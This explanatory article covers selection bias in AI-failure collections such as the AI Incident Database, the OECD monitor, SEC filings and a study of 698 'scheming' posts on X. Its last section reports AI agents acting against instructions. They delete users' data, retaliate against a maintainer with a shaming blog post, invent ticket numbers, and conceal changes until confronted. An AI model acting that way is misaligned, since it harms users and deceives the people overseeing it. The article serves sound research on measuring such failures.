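# Selection bias in collections of AI failures

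## Why collected failures do not give a failure rate

Much of what people know about AI failures comes from cases that somebody chose to report. A user posts a screenshot, a journalist writes a story, or a developer files a complaint on a public issue tracker. A company may publish a post-mortem, a written account of a failure and its causes, usually by the people who ran the system. Researchers gather these reports into case collections, which are not random samples of all the uses of a system. Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of entering a collection depends on what the collection is supposed to measure. Conspicuous failures are more likely to be included than unnoticed ones, so a collection can misstate both how often systems fail and in what ways.

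A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred. Case collections almost never include this denominator. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four possible explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms in a year: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Without a denominator, the data look the same under all four. The paper treats self-driving cars as an exception because regulators require crash reports and the miles driven are known, so crashes per million miles can be calculated.

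Even someone who could count the occasions would have to decide what an occasion is. Santoro notes that in a hospital it could be each output of an AI model, each decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms give very different rates depending on which of these is counted. Suppose 1,000 people each run a coding agent ten times, and 210 of them see one failure each while the rest see none. The failure rate is 2.1 percent per run, but 21 percent of users saw a failure.

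*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues (public complaints, bug reports and requests) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures, such as deleted files or false claims that a change had been undone. The readers rated 326 of the 547, or 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. This is a share of confirmed complaints, and it can't be converted into a failure rate because the issues don't include a count of coding sessions. People also seldom report trivial problems, and the readers removed functional bugs without operational impact, both of which raise the share of severe cases. Over 65 percent of the incidents arose in bug fixing and in setup or configuration, perhaps because these tasks are unusually risky for an agent, because developers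 use agents for them most often, or both.

### The count as a product of three things

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three factors that a raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a use leads to harm. The point can be written as a formula. Suppose failures come in several kinds. For each kind, let N be the number of occasions, p the failure rate, and q the reporting probability, meaning the chance that a failure of that kind, once it has happened, ends up in the collection. The expected number of cases is then the sum over all kinds:

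expected count = N₁p₁q₁ + N₂p₂q₂ + N₃p₃q₃ + …

The collector sees only the count on the left-hand side. Sorting the cases by kind gives a count for each kind, but each count is still a product of three unknowns. Knowing N would not separate p from q, because a rare failure that everyone reports can give the same count as a common failure that hardly anyone reports. The reporting probability is itself the product of the probabilities of clearing several hurdles. Mengesha and colleagues list six, from detecting the harm to fitting a database's definition.

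A case study by Mengesha and colleagues separates use from harm. They estimated how many conversations per year in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a user who had sought support. That number rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 percent to about a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news stories, rose from two to twelve. Anyone reading only the entries would have concluded that chatbots had become much more dangerous per conversation. The estimates are rough, since they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight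 of only 58.6 percent to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

### How a collection distorts the mix

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 AI agent runs, 10 end in a dramatic failure, such as a wiped database, and 200 end in a silent one, such as a wrong figure in a report that looks finished. Users report half of the dramatic failures and 1 percent of the silent ones.

| Kind of failure | Failures in 10,000 runs | Reporting probability | Expected cases in the collection |
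|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Silent | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Total | 210 | | 7 |

Dividing the collection's roughly seven cases by the 10,000 runs would give a failure rate of 0.07 percent, one-thirtieth of the true rate of 2.1 percent. The collection also overrepresents dramatic failures, which make up 71 percent of its cases but 5 percent of all failures in the runs.

The same seven cases could also come from an agent that fails far more often. Suppose the agent fails silently 2,000 times and users report one in a thousand of those failures. The collection would still hold five dramatic cases and two silent ones, but the true failure rate would be 20.1 percent. The collection can also change when the agent does not. Suppose there are still 210 failures, but users learn from a news story what to look for and report 5 percent of the silent ones. The collection would grow from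 seven cases to fifteen, and the dramatic share would fall from 71 to 33 percent.

The percentages in the example are invented, but the direction of the bias is realistic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute, legally visible and socially alarming events. In a less visible case from the collection of Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure and learned six months later, from a $2,400 bill, that it had chosen an enterprise-grade database. Without the bill, the case would not have been reported. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents, or 53 percent, as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The 53 percent is not the share of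 all AI failures that are silent, because a silent failure that no one ever finds has no chance of being reported.

The probability that a failure gets reported is rarely measured, because somebody first has to find the failures another way. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals by studying a sample of Medicare patients, whether or not anyone had filed a report about them. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2018 suffered harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that half of these events were missing from the hospitals' own systems, often because staff did not regard the event as harm. An older HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, had put the captured share at only 14 percent, and staff had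 not seen 61 percent of all the events as reportable. The two shares are not fully comparable, since the later review also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. Still, if harm at a hospital held steady at a quarter of patients while capture rose from 14 to 50 percent, its recorded harm would more than triple.

A common defence of case counts is that their trends can be trusted even where their levels cannot. In Mengesha and colleagues' careful version of this argument, a stable bias cancels when an analyst compares one period with another. This works only if the share of failures that enter the collection stays constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, gives two reasons why it may not. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. These effects work in opposite directions,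 and an analyst cannot tell from the counts alone which is larger.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes failures. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. It concludes that none of its counts estimates incidence, prevalence or vendor risk.

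*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends two ways to quantify the uncertainty, including the method of bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. With seven reports from 10,000 runs and no assumption about the other runs, the failure rate could be anything from 0.07 to 100 percent. If an analyst assumes that people report at least one failure in a hundred, the upper bound falls to 700 failures, or 7 percent. That reduction depends entirely on the assumption, which has to come from outside the collection.

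The other tool is the E-value, which applies to a comparison between two groups. If one group shows RR times the risk of the other, a hidden third factor would need a strength of at least RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) to account for the whole difference. For a ratio of 3, that is about 5.4. This threshold is less reassuring for a case collection, because unequal reporting only has to be as large as the difference it produces. If the users of one system report failures three times as readily as the users of another, two equally reliable systems will show a ratio of exactly 3.

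### Who answers, and who stays silent

The distortion arises even without different kinds of failure, as when a researcher asks a single yes-or-no question and some people are keener to answer than others. A motivated reporter is someone with an unusually strong reason to come forward, such as anger, professional interest, publicity, a legal duty or self-protection. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a voluntary, NASA-run reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics, and offers limited immunity from enforcement to those who file within ten days. The FAA acknowledges that some people may file to reduce their culpability after breaking a rule, though it considers this increasingly the exception.

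Let p be the true share of users who have met a failure, and suppose that they answer a survey r times as often as everyone else. Then

observed share = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 users have encountered a failure, p is 10 percent. Suppose 40 percent of those 100 answer the survey and 10 percent of the other 900 do, so r is 4. The survey then collects 40 answers from people who encountered a failure and 90 from people who did not, and the observed share is 40 out of 130, or 31 percent.

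The bias can also run downward. If only 10 of the 100 affected users answer, while 360 unaffected users do, the observed share is 10 out of 370, or 2.7 percent. This can happen because a manager may prefer not to discuss a project that failed, and an attacker will not announce a failed attack. The answers alone cannot be used to calculate r, the response rate of affected users divided by that of unaffected users. An observed 31 percent could therefore come from a true 10 percent with r = 4, a true 31 percent with r = 1, or a true 64 percent with r = ¼. Network sampling, in which researchers recruit respondents through their own contacts and the contacts of those contacts, also overrepresents well-connected people. Weighting by number of contacts can correct for that, but not for the people who don't respond.

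A very small difference in people's willingness to respond can distort an estimate. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) illustrates this with the polls before the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that voters split evenly, but 1.05 percent of those not planning to vote for Donald Trump tell a pollster so, compared with 0.95 percent of his supporters. The pooled polls then put his support at 47.5 percent, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point in willingness turns a tie into a five-point lead for the other side.

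### Why more cases by the same route do not help

Enlarging a collection makes its estimates more precise but does not remove selection bias. In the example of the 10,000 runs, seven cases are too few to say much about the mix. With a million runs and the same reporting habits, the collection would hold about 700 cases, 500 of them dramatic. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the dramatic share would run from about 68 to 75 percent, but the true share would still be 5 percent.

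Meng's paper explains why this happens in general. Let f be the fraction of the population that gets recorded, σ the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population, and ρ the correlation between that quantity and being recorded. For any sample, however it came about, the error of its average is

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample arose, provided the recorded values are accurate. The correlation ρ measures the selection bias. It is positive when high values are more likely to be included and negative when they are less likely to be. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, at about 1/√N in a population of N, but voluntary reporting does not ensure this. The number of cases enters the identity only through f, the fraction of the population covered, so an enormous collection can still cover too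 little of its population to make up for a modest ρ.

Meng converts this into an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ². For the election polls, he takes f as 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, and ρ as −0.005, a value he derived from a large election survey. The effective sample size is then about 400. Treating the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 5.

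The result is even worse for the survey of 1,000 users above, where a true 10 percent appeared as 31 percent. The correlation is about 0.27, so the 130 answers are roughly as accurate as a random sample of two people. A survey of a million users with the same response rates would collect 130,000 answers and be no more accurate.

A dataset's size can make up for selection bias only if it covers nearly the whole population. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about Meng's result, notes that a 99 percent sample would have almost no error even if the sampling were somewhat biased. Meng would probably trust a self-reported dataset covering 80 percent of a population over a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate, if people had similar reasons for not responding to each. Voluntary collections of AI failures may fall far short of such coverage. In the worked example, users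 reported seven failures out of 210, or 3 percent.

In principle, an analyst could correct the collection by dividing the number of cases in each group by that group's reporting probability. In the example, this gives 5/0.5 + 2/0.01 = 210, the true number of failures. But the analyst has to know that users report 1 percent of silent failures. An analyst who guessed 2 percent would get 110, as would one who guessed correctly but happened to receive one silent report instead of two. Meng notes that such estimates are extremely sensitive to errors in the weights, and that the reporting mechanism behind most large observational datasets is at best partly understood. The analyst cannot get the missing number from the collection either, because it contains only recorded cases and the correlation depends on how those differ from the unrecorded ones.

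### What a collection does support

Case collections are still useful, because one well-documented case proves that a failure can occur, however biased the reporting. The incident in which a coding agent claimed to have reverted a forbidden change that was still in place shows that such a failure is possible, but not whether it happens once in a hundred sessions or once in a million. A failure's absence from a collection does not prove that it cannot occur, because it may be rare or merely hard to notice.

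A report of a failure is only as reliable as the checking behind it. The FAA does not treat its reports as verified facts, and notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder. A count of verified, distinct cases can give a minimum for the number of harms, but that minimum may be far below the true number, as when only seven of 210 failures are recorded.

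Collections are also good at suggesting causes. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* describes the reporters' narratives as an exceptionally rich source for human factors research and training. A narrative can record details that a failure rate does not, such as what the operator asked for, what the system did, and which safeguard was missing. The resulting explanations are hypotheses that researchers still have to test on cases where the supposed cause was present and nothing went wrong. A collection of failures excludes those cases by definition. *The Agent Incident Registry* acknowledges this gap in its own records, noting that people seldom report the controls that worked.

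The third use is early warning. A handful of similar reports from unconnected people is a reason to investigate, even before anyone can estimate a rate. The FAA advises against using reports from its own system to determine distributions or trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents.

### Four devices, and the error each one targets

One way to estimate a failure rate is to draw a random sample from a defined population, such as all of a system's sessions in one month, whether or not anyone complained about them. This addresses the problem that some failures are more likely to be reported than others. Because each case has a known chance of selection, researchers can also calculate the estimate's uncertainty, as the National Academies explain in a discussion of aviation safety data. A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 runs above would contain about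 six failures on average, enough to place the rate at very roughly 1 to 4 percent. About three times in four, it would contain no dramatic failures, because only one run in a thousand has one. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to discover rare disasters, and it works for silent failures only if the reviewers can recognise them.

A held-out collection is a set of cases that researchers use to test their categories or claims, but not to build them. Researchers use it to check for overfitting, which is devising categories that suit the cases at hand and then taking the good fit as confirmation. If the held-out cases were collected by the same route as the original ones, they have the same reporting bias.

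In a blinded evaluation, people judge cases without knowing facts that could sway them, such as where a case came from, what hypothesis is being tested, or how another rater labelled it. Blinding is meant to keep judges' expectations from biasing their judgments, but it does not correct bias in how the cases were selected.

External contributors, people outside the research team and its contacts, can supply cases that the team and its contacts would miss. If two lists of cases come from independent sources, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both lists missed, a method called capture-recapture. However, external contributors still choose which cases to send, and like everyone else, they cannot report failures that nobody noticed.

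## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, built from news reports

Two large public collections of AI failures draw on news reports. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that developers could learn from one another's failures, much as the aviation industry learns from accident investigations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies mostly on software to find and sort the stories.

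### Who submits, and what counts as one incident

Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. The report must describe "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that contributors need only a plausible argument that a harm occurred. In March 2025, the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

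Each entry should be one event, but it is often hard to say where an event begins and ends. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter the scandal once or enter the harm to each family separately. Chatbots pose a similar problem because one with millions of users can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The proposed solution is to file repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harms.

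Entries therefore differ greatly in how many harms they cover. Of the twelve entries from 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question about chatbots and self-harm, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A language model estimated that the twelve entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

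The OECD monitor does not yet take submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (an AI system led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could), and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar records to check for duplicates.

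The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that its software is likely to misclassify later coverage as a separate event. Coverage of a trial held a year after a crash could therefore create a second record. The monitor also defines harm broadly, to include breaches of intellectual property and labour rights. One record concerns a lawsuit by the data company Icecat over OpenAI's use of its product database in training, and another covers a Human Rights Watch report on labour rights violations by gig platforms around the world.

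### Six filters between a failure and an entry

A failure must pass six filters to appear in either collection, and its chance of passing them all is the reporting probability in the count formula. Someone must notice the failure (detection), connect it to an AI system (attribution) and write it down (recording). The information must reach the public (disclosure), the collection's editors or software must find it (capture), and the failure must fit the collection's definition (scope).

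*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a conspicuous failure that passed all six. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. A car in a waterway is hard to overlook, and when it has no driver, the software is an obvious possible cause. The operator has reason to record the loss of a vehicle and can hardly hide an accident on a public road from reporters. An editor already collecting robotaxi stories will probably find the coverage, and property damage clearly fits the definition.

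Suppose an employer's screening software misreads a gap in a qualified applicant's CV and gives her a low score. She receives a standard rejection, and the employer sees only the applicants who scored well, so probably nobody notices. If she suspects an error, she can't tell whether she was rejected because of the software, a recruiter or a stronger candidate. The employer's records show her score but not that it was wrong, and the employer has little reason to publish a mistake that might get it sued. If she complains on social media, neither collection is likely to record the case until a journalist writes about it. Even then, an editor has to decide whether the wrong score was a harm.

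Differences in the chance of passing each filter multiply. As an invented example, suppose the robotaxi accident has a 95 percent chance of passing each of six filters, and the hiring error has a 50 percent chance. The accident then enters the collection 74 percent of the time and the hiring error 1.6 percent, a 47-fold difference. A collection can therefore miss nearly all failures of some kind even if no single filter is especially strict.

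A public accusation can get a hard-to-notice failure past several filters at once. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry on the allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. The allegation counts as one entry, no matter how many applicants the tools scored.

### What the growth in counts can show

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD monitor's count of incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure for 2025, about 330 a month. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and finds that some grew as a share of the coverage, some shrank, and others rose and fell.

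For a single kind of failure, the growth in a count is the product of three factors:

growth in count = growth in use × growth in failure rate × growth in reporting

The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 362/233, or 1.55. If use grew 1.5-fold and reporting did not change, the failure rate rose by only about 4 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Growth in use | Change in reporting probability | Implied change in failure rate |
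|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | None | Up 4% |
| 1.5-fold | Up 20% | Down 14% |
| 1.5-fold | Down 20% | Up 29% |
| 2-fold | None | Down 22% |
| None | None | Up 55% |

Chance adds further uncertainty. If incidents enter the database independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for growth in the count runs from about 1.32-fold to 1.83-fold. If use grew 1.5-fold and reporting was stable, that interval corresponds to anything from a 12 percent fall in the failure rate to a 22 percent rise.

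Reporting has probably not been stable, because the editors' own work affects it. Atherton describes how stories about AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work backwards. Kosovo accounts for about 15 of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026, and for 14 of the 25 categorized as political influence operations. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country. For the previous three months, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported 109 additions, many of them from searches of Balkan news sources for incidents it had missed.

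These searches also change the counts for past years. More than 30 of the incidents added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025, so an annual total based on incident date can keep growing months after the year ends. A recent year may show few incidents only because nobody has gone back to search it yet.

The OECD monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. The OECD is relabelling the earlier records by the new method, but until it finishes, part of the 3.5-fold rise between 2022 and 2025 could come from the change of method. The current rate is also unclear, because the OECD's methodology page gives around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and around 30 in another. The monitor's total rose from about 18,935, when the newest record in the OECD list was dated 10 November 2026, to about 19,565, when the newest was dated 2 December.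 That is about 29 a day, but the increase may include relabelled older records.

One way to adjust for media attention is to divide the number of reported incidents by the amount of AI news. The OECD notes that incidents have gone down as a share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This is evidence against attributing the whole rise in reported incidents to greater danger, because AI news in general grew at least as fast. But the share doesn't measure how often systems fail, because AI news also includes product launches, investments and policy debates, which can multiply without anyone using AI more. If these stories grow faster than use, the share of incidents can fall even while systems fail more often.

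A total also combines kinds of failure whose counts moved in different directions. TIME reported that incidents of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Some of these shifts may reflect changes in what journalists cover. In a review of its older records, the AI Incident Database found that coverage of robot incidents declined significantly after 2018 while coverage of self-driving vehicles kept growing, and suggested that this was because journalists had shifted their focus.

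### Attempts to estimate the denominator

Mengesha and colleagues estimate use with data from outside the collection. They first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. They then rank the available evidence, putting direct measurement, such as vehicle crash filings, first, estimates that combine partial sources second, and expert judgement third. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

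Their framework also shows how easily uncertainty about use can hide a trend. Each estimate gets an uncertainty factor u, so that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u with 95 percent probability. If an analyst knows the amount of use in 2024 and in 2025 only to within a factor of 2, and the two errors are independent, the ratio of the two years is uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. Estimated growth of 1.5-fold could then be anything from 0.56-fold to 4-fold. Even with stable reporting, a 1.55-fold rise in incidents would be compatible with a failure rate that fell by 61 percent or one that nearly tripled. The range is narrower if the same error affects both years, because much of it then cancels.

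*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents involving frontier AI with an index of its usage, and tests the ratio by leaving out one or two components at a time. This can reveal whether a single unusual data source drives the result, but not whether all the sources share a bias, such as a general rise in press interest.

### Why reports per incident do not measure attention

The number of reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database is an unreliable measure of how much public attention the incident received, because it depends heavily on who submitted reports. Richards and colleagues found that a few people had submitted hundreds of reports, while most contributors had submitted only one. The most prolific submitters were current or former editors. A single prolific submitter can supply many of the reports on an incident.

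Suppose newspapers publish 40 articles about each of two incidents. An editor interested in one of them adds 30 articles to the database, and another contributor adds one article about the other. The database then shows 30 times as much coverage of the first incident, although newspapers covered both equally. A researcher could instead run the same news search for every incident, or at least check whether the ranking holds after removing the most prolific submitters. The OECD monitor's article counts don't depend on volunteers, but the four-day window means they reflect the first burst of coverage. A scandal that builds over months may look minor or appear as several separate events.

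### Company filings as an alternative source

Companies know about some failures that never reach the press, so their own disclosures are an obvious place to look. In the United States, listed companies must disclose material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often known AI incidents appear in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then read what each company filed over the following twelve months.

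Filings specifically mentioned only four of the 307 incidents and covered another three through a directly related legal consequence. These seven substantive disclosures represent 2.3 percent of the incidents. Filings contained general language about AI risk after 278 incidents, but that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. Extending the search to 24 months did not change the overall share.

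The companies didn't necessarily break the law by not disclosing the other 300 incidents in their filings, since an incident can seriously harm people and still be too small to matter to investors in a very large company. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the 307 incidents. The disclosed incidents tended to involve large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. For example, Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its robotaxi unit, Cruise. The study found no sign that more severe incidents were more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosures it could easily have missed such a pattern.

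Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used more incidents and a more lenient test, checking whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk involved. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and found 1,901 for which a company had made filings both before and after the event. In half of these, the company had not disclosed the type of risk in either filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent.

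The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies were evidently warning about more kinds of AI risk, but such warnings don't show whether an incident has already happened. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

Securities filings are therefore a poor replacement for news reports. They favour failures that are expensive for the company, and they leave out most of the organisations involved. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The EU AI Act doesn't solve this problem for outside researchers, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public.

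Both studies also started from incidents already in public databases. They show that filings rarely repeat what the press has reported, but they couldn't find failures that companies disclosed to investors but journalists didn't cover. To find those, a researcher would have to search the filings first and then look for the same events in the databases.

### The editors' case for the database

Paeth and colleagues describe the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur, and the editors do not need an unbiased sample for that. A company about to launch a chatbot for patients with eating disorders can learn from the helpline chatbot that gave such patients dieting advice, without knowing how often chatbots do this. Atherton's search in Kosovo makes sense for the same reason. It preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, although it made the counts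 harder to compare over time.

It is less certain that developers can learn much from news stories. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports generally lack the technical detail needed to avoid repeating a mistake. The database has tried to fill this gap by inviting the companies responsible to respond, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have received a response since that effort began. Richards and colleagues contrast this with the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Another researcher could identify 24 detailed sources of risk in that case because official investigators had published their findings, which seldom happens with AI incidents outside transport.

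Richards and colleagues see more value in the database as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react. They compared similar incidents that did and did not lead to a public response, and found that knowing who was responsible did not necessarily bring more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the greatest demand for legislation. They acknowledge that these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general, because public reactions also help get an incident into the news.

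## 698 cases of AI scheming gathered from posts on X

Most AI failures reach the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor only after a journalist has written about them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to avoid relying on journalists by searching X for users' own screenshots. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with the monthly number rising from 65 to 319.

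Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system pursues a goal its developers or users didn't intend and conceals its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. The 698 incidents belong to a broader category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which also covers anything that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it. A single misaligned action is enough, even without concealment. The collection therefore includes a coding agent that pushed code to a production repository against explicit instructions, as well as an agent that pretended for seven hours to be a different AI model. They don't report how many of the 698 cases meet the strict definition.

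### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

An automated search collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of shock, and came with an image or a link to a shared chat. The scheming words ranged from "sandbagging" and "without permission" to everyday words such as "problem" and "plan". The expressions of shock included "wtf", "yikes" and the skull emoji. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then discarded those that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. The last step took the posts that scored 5 or more and merged reports of the same event.

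| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after pre-screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the denominators are posts, not sessions with an AI system.

The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. At that score, scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A cut-off of 6 would leave 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7, the level meant to concern a sceptical expert, would leave 30. A stricter definition also reduces the total. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation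 METR, includes only cases where an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and it lists 44.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models tend to use only a narrow band of a rating scale. If Claude gives a 5 to most moderately convincing posts, a small change in the model or its instructions could move hundreds of incidents across the cutoff.

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh published his own account and the agent's owner released its standing instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. It is good evidence that an agent can retaliate against a person who obstructs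 it, even if the other 697 cases are unreliable.

Merging was necessary because a single viral story can produce many posts. One incident, in which an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. It wrongly split the matplotlib dispute in two and merged six different users' reports of Claude deleting their data. A review of every group with three or more posts corrected these errors. The study describes this review as manual, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

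The review seems to have introduced errors of its own. It split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. But according to the study's descriptions, two of the posts are about the deletion of a production database, two are about the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of mistakes by several agents, so there should probably have been two incidents. The database deletion may also be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly matter in a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures count incidents by when somebody posted about them, which can be long after they happened.

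### Who posts, and what they can notice

The choice of platform already favours people who are motivated to report scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because its users include professionals who deploy AI systems and people interested in AI safety. These users know what scheming is, have reasons to look for it, and have followers who will want to hear about it. The search then favours users who took a screenshot and described the event in alarmed or accusing language. It would miss a user who restored a deleted file from a backup without posting about it.

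Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are likely to be dramatic enough to post about, to come from technically literate users, and to exclude companies where confidentiality rules prevent staff from sharing transcripts. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases collected in 2026. The large number of coding incidents is therefore weak evidence that coding agents misbehave more than AI systems used in, say, hospitals or schools.

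Collections of user reports also miss scheming that an AI system successfully conceals, because the user has nothing to post. In many of the study's examples, the user had already become suspicious. Claude removed explicit content from a user's configuration file and admitted it when confronted. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits, until the user challenged it. The study found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer, and suggests that users may not notice them. If AI systems became better at concealment, the number of reported cases could fall even as the danger grew.

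The count also includes ordinary malfunctions, which inflate it. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive when told to clear the cache. This case is among the 698, even though Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe it as a misinterpreted instruction and told Claude, which scored the posts, to assume a mundane error when in doubt. They concede that the more severe harms are difficult to verify as scheming, and that poor comprehension may explain several of them better. People can also doctor screenshots, although Claude was instructed to penalise jokes, scams and promotional posts. The true number of scheming-related events is almost certainly higher than 698, as they argue, but an unknown share of the 698 are not scheming-related.

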